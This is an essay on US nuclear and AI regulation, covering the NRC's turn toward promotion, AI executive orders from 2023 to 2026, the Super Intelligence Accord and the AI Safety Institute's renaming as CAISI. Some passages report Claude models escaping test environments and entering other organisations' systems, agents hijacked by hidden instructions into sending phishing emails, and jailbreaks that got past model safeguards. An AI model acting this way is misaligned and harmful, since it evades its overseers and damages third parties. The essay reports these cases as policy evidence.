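*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks later cost increases down by component and cause. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the rise came from "soft" costs such as engineering and the supervision of labour. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Soft costs and the costs of regulation partly overlap, since a rule that changes halfway through construction also creates work for engineers and supervisors.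 Still, these findings do not support the idea that safety equipment alone made reactors unaffordable.

Cancelled orders are even harder to blame on the NRC. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only four in 1975, the NRC's first year, according to historical tables from the US Energy Information Administration. They placed their last orders of the century in 1978 and eventually cancelled all 41 reactors ordered after 1973. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles demand in a decade. It stopped growing in 1974 and then resumed at a much slower rate, so the demand that utilities had ordered these plants to meet never appeared.

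Interest rates also rose, and the rate that American banks charged their best corporate customers passed 20 per cent in 1980. This matters a great deal for a plant that earns nothing until it is finished. For illustration, take a plant with $1 billion of construction work, spread evenly over the building period:

| Building time | Total at 7 per cent interest | Total at 14 per cent interest |
|---|---|---|
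| 6 years | $1.24 billion | $1.57 billion |
| 12 years | $1.57 billion | $2.60 billion |

Six extra years add about $330 million at the lower rate and more than $1 billion at the higher one. Critics of the NRC can fairly reply that high interest rates made regulatory delay ruinous. But utilities also slowed construction when they ran short of cash or no longer needed the power, and high rates made those delays ruinous too, so no single percentage of the final bill can be attributed to the regulator.

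A later episode offers a partial test. Expecting a wave of new reactors, the NRC expanded its budget from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010 and its staff from 3,100 to over 4,000. By 2010 companies had applied to build 28 reactors. Then cheap shale gas, slow growth in demand and the Fukushima accident ended most of the projects. Longstreth and colleagues say this happened before anyone had fully tested the NRC's licensing system. Two reactors were built, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and they give the critics some support, because a licence meant to prevent late surprises required the owner to take 180 small design changes through a formal NRC amendment process.

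The evidence shows that NRC requirements raised costs, sometimes for little gain in safety, but it does not show that the AEC would have built the cancelled plants if Congress had kept it intact.

### A new mission and new orders, 2024 to 2026

By the 2020s most of Congress accepted the argument that nuclear power was over-regulated. Both parties wanted more low-emission electricity, and start-ups were proposing small reactors that did not fit rules written for large water-cooled ones. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy (ADVANCE) Act. The law cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the safe use of nuclear energy.

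The NRC adopted a new mission statement in January 2025. The old one described licensing and regulation as a way to give reasonable assurance that the public was protected. In the new one, printed in a timeline of the NRC's first 50 years, the agency protects public health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This makes deployment part of the agency's purpose for the first time, but it is not a duty to promote like the AEC's, since the NRC does not have to develop reactors or find customers for them.

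President Trump went further in February 2025 with an executive order that put the NRC and other independent agencies under a system in which the White House reviews their draft regulations. The NRC had long shown draft rules to the public before formally proposing them, but the new system prevents this. *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the AI industry, describes the review as the first step in a gradual loss of independence.

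Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks". It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It gave the agency 18 months to revise all its regulations, set deadlines for licensing decisions, and called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing. It also told the NRC to consult the energy and defence departments, both of which wanted new reactors, about radiation limits.

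In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden, and gave no reason. The law lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The remaining commissioners could now see that they might lose their jobs at any time, whether or not a safety decision had contributed to Hanson's dismissal.

The NRC quickly proposed new rules. Its 553-page proposal of 1 July 2026 would change licensing, oversight and the choice of reactor sites, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). The same month, it proposed fixed thresholds to replace the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur,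 both Democrats, counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and asked what results would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed.

In October the NRC finished the first major reactor rule under the order, which lets companies support a commercial application with evidence from test reactors run under the Department of Energy or the military. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. A second rule finished that month is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year.

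In November the NRC announced that the ACRS would concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). There is a good case for this change. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit, interviewed regulators and committee members and found that reviews of familiar water-cooled designs were slow and generally not useful. But the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island was a fairly familiar design, and the ACRS had asked for more study of it. The failure in 1979 was that the staff set that advice aside, and narrowing the committee's role would not prevent the staff from doing so again.

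The NRC was also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had given the NRC nine priority recommendations in May 2025, including some on staffing for advanced reactor reviews. GAO (2026) reported that the NRC had carried out none of them by June 2026.

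### Reform or relapse?

Supporters of these changes can point to the NRC's technical review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, which took 18 months and finished nine months ahead of schedule and 11 per cent under budget. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argued in June 2026 that rising demand for electricity required faster licensing and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Reform also has support beyond the White House. In September 2026 a House committee unanimously approved six bills on NRC staffing, hearings, technical review and related matters (Finan 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*).

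Others see the AEC's conflict returning. In July 2026 House Democrats objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). Rita Baranwal, a former head of nuclear energy at the Department of Energy who now works for a reactor company, said in 2026 that dealing with the NRC "feels like a partnership". She meant it as praise, and an AEC official in 1965 might also have taken it as praise.

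The NRC has drifted towards promotion, judging by the signs described earlier. Its written mission has moved towards deployment, its commissioners are less secure in their posts, and it has lost hundreds of staff while its workload grows. But it can still refuse a licence, which is its most important legal power, and the Department of Energy runs the reactor programmes. The pressure on the NRC to promote comes mostly from the president, with some help from Congress, whereas the AEC's came from its own statute and ambitions. A later president could reverse much of the pressure on the NRC.

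None of this yet shows that American reactors have become less safe. Faster reviews could come from cutting pointless work or from missing problems, and review times alone can't show which. The reactors licensed under the new rules will need years of operation before anyone can tell.

### Aviation, offshore drilling and Japan

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows that changing the wording of an agency's mandate can have little effect. Its founding law of 1958 made it responsible for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, Congress removed the duty to promote and made safety the agency's highest priority. But the new law kept a duty to encourage the development of aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text wanted to address a public perception that the FAA's duties conflicted,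 and they wrote that they did not intend to change its organisation or functions.

More than two decades later, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. In 2020 the House transportation committee reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. American airlines had become much safer since 1996, but removing the word "promote" had not protected the FAA's engineers from pressure to help an important manufacturer.

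The Interior Department split up the Minerals Management Service more thoroughly after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. In 2010 it moved revenue collection to a separate office, and in 2011 it divided the remaining work between a bureau that leases the seabed and a bureau that enforces safety. In 2016 the GAO found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The staff now worked for an agency with a clearer purpose, but they still lacked some of the procedures and skills they needed, much as the NRC's staff did in 1979.

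Japan made the largest change. In September 2012 it replaced the regulator inside its industry ministry with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. A "no-return rule" was meant to stop its staff from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority wrote stricter standards against earthquakes and tsunamis and applied them to existing plants. Only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident were back in operation by the end of 2024. That year the authority formally rejected a reactor restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga plant.

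Such a refusal would have been hard to imagine before 2011, but separation was only one of the changes since then. The authority also had new rules and a public that remembered the accident. Pressure to run reactors soon returned. In 2023 the government moved control over the maximum operating life of reactors from the safety law to a law under the industry ministry. The authority approved its part of the plan four to one, and the dissenting commissioner said the change was not based on new safety evidence.

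### Carrigan's test of mixed mandates

Individual cases are a poor guide to whether mixed mandates cause failure, because people usually examine an agency's structure only after a disaster. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Carrigan tried to avoid this problem by comparing many US agencies before studying one case in detail. He used the scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes under President George W. Bush for their planning, management and results. Regulators with other major functions scored lower than both agencies that only regulated and agencies that did not regulate at all.

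That pattern gives the usual case for separation limited support. The scores measured how well officials met the budget office's standards, not how well they prevented accidents. Congress may also give several jobs to agencies whose work was already difficult, in which case the low scores would partly reflect that difficulty.

Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, which had an apparent conflict of interest because it both collected revenue from leases and oversaw offshore safety. He found that separate divisions already did these two jobs and had little to do with each other, so the lease revenue does not easily explain why safety rules were weak. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties had wanted more offshore drilling, and they had little reason to demand stricter rules because the industry had a good record on large spills before 2010. A separate safety agency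 would have answered to the same politicians. It would also have needed to coordinate with the leasing office, since the location of drilling affects how dangerous it is.

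## Executive Order 14110, its rescission and the orders that followed

Congress wrote the AEC's two duties into a statute in 1954 and had to pass another statute to separate them twenty years later. American policy on AI safety has rested mostly on executive orders, which a president can issue and cancel without Congress. President Biden signed the most important one, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In 2026 Trump brought back government testing of AI models in a different form.

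### What the 2023 order required

Executive Order 14110 gave more than twenty federal agencies instructions with deadlines of 30 to 365 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. Its strictest demand on companies concerned "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping someone without expertise to make a biological weapon. A company developing one had to report to the Commerce Department its training plans, its measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour.

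Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed to reach 10^26 operations, and about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent. As far as outsiders could tell, no company had yet released a model trained with that many operations. One advantage of the threshold was that a company knows its computing plans in advance. But training methods improve, so a later model could fall below the threshold and still be more capable than an earlier one above it.

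The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that allows the president to demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The Act let Biden require reports without waiting for Congress, though some Republican members objected that lawmakers had never meant it for supervising a new technology. The order gave Commerce no power to stop a release, so if a company reported an alarming test result, officials could ask it to wait but would have needed another law to force it to.

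The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside Commerce, to write guidelines for red-team testing and extend its AI risk management framework to cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code. NIST's guidelines are voluntary, but the order tied the compulsory reports to them, so its testing methods would have had more influence than usual.

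The order also promoted AI. Its section on innovation and competition told agencies to ease visas for AI specialists, give academic researchers access to computing power, and clarify when inventors who use AI can get a patent. The order also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI use by their staff. Biden spread the work across the government, and no agency both promoted AI and licensed it, so the order did not create a dual mandate like the AEC's. Still, the Commerce Department had both promotion and safety tasks, since it includes both the patent office and NIST.

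### The rescission and the AI Action Plan

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same order and date. Other accounts often credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Even a later executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), credits 14179 with revoking "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

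Executive Order 14179 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's revoked order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan. Vice-President JD Vance delivered the same message at the AI summit in Paris that February.

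The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan treated winning the AI race as essential to national security and the economy. It proposed fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI. But it also called for government tests of advanced models for national security risks, research into how models work and how to control them, and tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

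The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. This narrowed what the government counted as AI risk but did not necessarily promote the industry. Executive Order 14179's stated aim of dominance is clearer evidence of a turn towards promotion. Trump's order treated the earlier safety policy mainly as an obstacle to the benefits of AI, although Biden's order had presented safety as a condition for getting them.

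### What the rescission changed

The compulsory reports ended after Commerce had already begun to collect them. In January 2024, the Biden White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to require test results and other information from developers of the most powerful systems. In April 2025, the budget office also replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI, but kept some safeguards for uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

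The permanent reporting system never took effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made companies report every quarter on large training runs and computing clusters. It took public comments until October and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Nor had it finished an earlier rule that would have made American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. The rescission therefore stopped a reporting system that was still being developed, and ended few requirements that companies were used to meeting.

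Arrangements that did not depend on the order survived. In 2023, 15 companies had made promises to the Biden White House that included testing their models before release. Revoking the order did not cancel those promises, though the new administration had no particular reason to hold the companies to them. The US institute, NIST's testing body, continued under a new name. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in place, giving it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out other leading companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

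Biden's computing threshold of 10^26 operations survived in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, which made large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump responded in December with Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge state laws on AI. In March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard to Congress, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the proposal as overriding state AI laws without creating any new regulator. Until then, nearly all of the administration's actions on AI regulation had reduced it.

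### Executive Order 14409 and the return of testing

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, started a debate inside the government about how quickly AI could find weaknesses in computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern. Officials drafted an order that asked companies to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before public release. The White House dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, and two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that asked for 30 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported.

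Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. NIST and several White House offices had only a consulting role. The director of the NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

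A developer could ask the government whether a model in training met that standard. If it did, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Government and developer would choose those partners together, so that operators of hospitals, banks and other essential services could fix their weaknesses before attackers could use the model. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licences or permits for AI models.

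The two presidents' orders differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a computing threshold | Those above a threshold of cyber capability |
| Main dangers | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks; models evading human control | Cyber attacks |
| What the government gets | Company reports, including test results | Access to the model itself |
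| Duty on companies | Compulsory reports | Voluntary participation |
| Lead body | Commerce Department | NSA, with the Treasury and Homeland Security |

Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the June order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. That seems right. Testing a model directly can reveal things its developer missed or preferred not to report, and a threshold based on measured ability avoids the main weakness of counting computing operations. But a company can refuse to take part, which it could not lawfully do under the reporting duty that Trump had revoked. The new test also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would not qualify.

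The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety (making AI systems act in line with human values) to security (protecting systems against attack). It identifies possible gaps if a major developer stays out, if the NSA draws its criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. The order provided no new money. It required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for information about software weaknesses, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one in its 2027 budget.

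In a national security memorandum signed three days after the order, Trump told the same part of government to speed up its use of AI and make the best models widely available to its staff. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the department both tests advanced models and is a keen customer for them. This could make the testing more careful, because the military does not want to rely on software that fails or leaks secrets, and the memorandum requires adopted systems to be reliable and controllable. It could also make officials reluctant to upset a supplier they need.

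The voluntary approach had at least one exception. The administration required Anthropic to suspend access to an advanced model with strong cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to cooperate. Companies that see the government force a competitor to withdraw a model may become more willing to volunteer their own for testing, or more careful about what they show officials.

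### The Accord and the new name

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

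The Accord sets out four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that they help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into other systems themselves. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems. These commitments cover more dangers than Executive Order 14409, but under the Accord the government does not do the testing.

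The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models, called the Accord only "a start". The text allows for later laws or regulations.

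The six companies agreed to deadlines in December. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter in October. According to Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by the same day how it planned to introduce technical controls. The companies also promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

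Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. A company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law defines those auditors' duties and punishes serious failures. Under the Accord, the companies will write the standards that their auditors check them against. This is still better than having no outside auditor, and an auditor who resigned or reported serious faults could embarrass a company. How much the audits achieve will depend on whether the auditors can see enough and whether anyone publishes what they find.

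On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". In most technical writing, superintelligence means an intellect far beyond human ability. The order applies the name to everything that US law defines as AI, including simple systems that make predictions or recommendations. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump had asked his followers on social media to choose between two names, and "Super Intelligence" received 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes.

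The naming order changed no company's duties. It exempts existing regulations, contracts and grants, and Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that it cannot change the word used in statutes. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in early December some agencies were still using both terms, and that California's governor had ordered the state government to keep the old one. The order's reasons are promotional, as it calls for a name that reflects the technology's "limitless opportunities".

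### The case for voluntary oversight, and against it

The administration argues that America leads in AI because it has refused to burden its companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's policies as "overreaching and harmful" and presents their removal as the start of a new period of innovation. In September 2026 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold innovation back. On this view cooperation also serves security, because companies will show the government their best models sooner if they do not fear that officials will use that access to block a release.

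The administration's argument has some merit. Companies know far more about their own models than any agency does, and under a compulsory system they can file reports that comply with the rules but reveal little. Licensing could also favour large firms that can afford lawyers, or delay models that defenders need to repair their networks. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024 though no law required it. The argument is weaker against Executive Order 14110, which never required anyone to obtain a licence. A company with a few large training runs a year could have reported them to Commerce for little compared with what the training cost.

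Critics object most to the lack of public information. On 9 September 2026 a coalition wrote to Trump asking his administration to publish the confidential framework behind Executive Order 14409 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since the tasks could help attackers or let developers train their models to the test. They seem to have less reason to keep the rules for companies secret. Unless the rules are public, outsiders cannot tell what the government may do with a model or what happens if it finds something dangerous.

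Companies objected to the 90-day period in the draft, and it fell to 30 days. This supports the critics' other complaint, that the industry has too much influence over the terms. Thirty days may still be long enough, because developers were releasing new models every few months and a three-month wait could have taken up much of a model's useful life. But a body that depends on voluntary cooperation has little bargaining power when companies call its requests unreasonable.

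### Orders and statutes

An executive order mainly tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. It does not create law or override state laws, as JD Supra's *White House Issues Executive Order* explains in discussing the December 2025 order. This is why Biden needed the Defense Production Act to demand reports, and why Trump could tell his officials to fight California's AI law but could not repeal it. The next president can revoke an order without giving reasons or winning a vote in Congress.

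A statute is much harder to remove, since Congress must pass a repeal and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A finished regulation is in between, because an agency normally has to issue another regulation to withdraw it. If Commerce had completed its reporting rule in 2024, the new administration could still have withdrawn it, but only through a further decision, and probably with a public explanation. The Accord is weaker than any of these, since the government cannot enforce it and the companies can abandon it at any time.

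Durability is an advantage only if the rule is good, and a statute also protected the AEC's dual mandate. A computing threshold written into federal law in 2023 might have become outdated. Executive orders let Biden and Trump respond to new models within months, while Congress was still discussing bills. In July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, one bill would have required certain models to be tested before release, and a separate draft proposed a framework for transparency and security testing.

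A statute can combine the two approaches by setting the duty to report or test and letting an agency update the threshold. Congress had passed no such law when Trump returned to office. It also had not established the US institute by statute, so the Commerce Department could change the institute's name and duties without a vote in Congress.

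## The US AI Safety Institute and its two new names

The Commerce Department, which exists to promote American industry, announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It placed the institute inside NIST, one of its agencies. The institute's first tasks were to support standards for testing AI models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study new risks. It could not license a model, inspect a company or block a release, and companies worked with it voluntarily.

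In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations to help write guidelines. In August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it early access to their models.

That November the institute published a test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the testers examined the model's biological and cyber abilities, its software and AI development skills, and its safeguards. The model beat its predecessor in every area. The institute also disclosed that the testers got past the safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse), though this was unwelcome news about a leading American company.

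The institute published its results on OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released the full version. Testing before release could help the developer fix problems, but the public learned the results only after the model was on sale.

### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards were voluntary.

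Lutnick made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. He also told it to compare American and foreign AI systems, follow the spread of foreign ones, and look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' products. Abroad, it was supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help ensure that the United States dominated international AI standards.

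Opposing foreign regulation and securing American dominance are promotional duties. A trade official might reasonably have them, but they have nothing to do with finding out whether a model is dangerous. Judged by its written mandate, CAISI had moved towards promotion. Its role as the main contact for companies is harder to judge, since any voluntary tester has to stay in touch with them, but companies would be seeking help from the same office that assesses their models.

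CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept most of the institute's testing work. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate risks to national security, and Lutnick named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Its list of tasks no longer included authenticating AI-generated content or the general aim, which the department had stated in February 2024, of reducing "AI safety risks".

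Lutnick also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. Testers can show that a model writes working attack code much more easily than they can show in advance that a future model would evade human control. A strict reading of "demonstrable" could therefore exclude some of the dangers that led governments to create safety institutes, though the statement did not forbid work on them.

People with very different views of regulation agreed that an important part of the institute's work had survived. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*, the economist Sebastien Laye was glad to see fewer safety worries and more innovation. But he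 also thought the change had broadened the mission, because the centre would now evaluate foreign models as well as American ones.

The institute could easily have disappeared. Trump had revoked the order that shaped its work and called for a review of everything done under that order, and many of his supporters distrusted the institute because they saw its staff as regulators. In March 2025 the Brookings commentary had urged the administration to keep the testing "under whatever name". The new name may have allowed the testers to stay.

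### Measuring the Chinese competition

In his AI Action Plan, Trump told CAISI to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

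CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could take control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

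These are useful warnings for a business choosing a model. Lutnick presented them as a sales victory, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that reliance on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His remarks show that the department wanted the measurements to help sell American AI, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

CAISI's later evaluations were more restrained. In December 2025 it described Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. It also reported that Kimi scored 93.1 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 91.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On politically sensitive subjects, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party talking points in the test when the questions were in Chinese, and 7 per cent when they were in English.

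On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It used a method that psychologists developed for exams, known as item response theory. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compares how the best American and Chinese scores have risen over time.

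CAISI publishes the scores on a scale where every 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, which prevents developers from training their models on the questions but also prevents outsiders from checking the result. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check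 that it was running the model properly.

It also reported that, on five of seven benchmarks, V4 was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. Seven months earlier, Commerce had advertised the opposite result for an older DeepSeek model. An office concerned only with selling American AI would have had good reason to omit the new comparison.

But the evaluations of particular models that NIST lists from after June 2025 all concern Chinese developers, with American models included for comparison. These later evaluations contain nothing comparable to the institute's 2024 finding that testers could get round Claude's safeguards. This is the clearest sign of drift in the institute's published work, though it had not stopped testing American models.

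### New agreements and two departing directors

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). They joined OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to five major American developers. The new participants agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2024, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These versions are useful for testing because a model with safeguards may refuse to help design a weapon even if it is capable of doing so.

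Later that month, Commerce removed the section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and in July Reuters still described the centre as testing unreleased models from leading laboratories.

CAISI had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic that year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Yet the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

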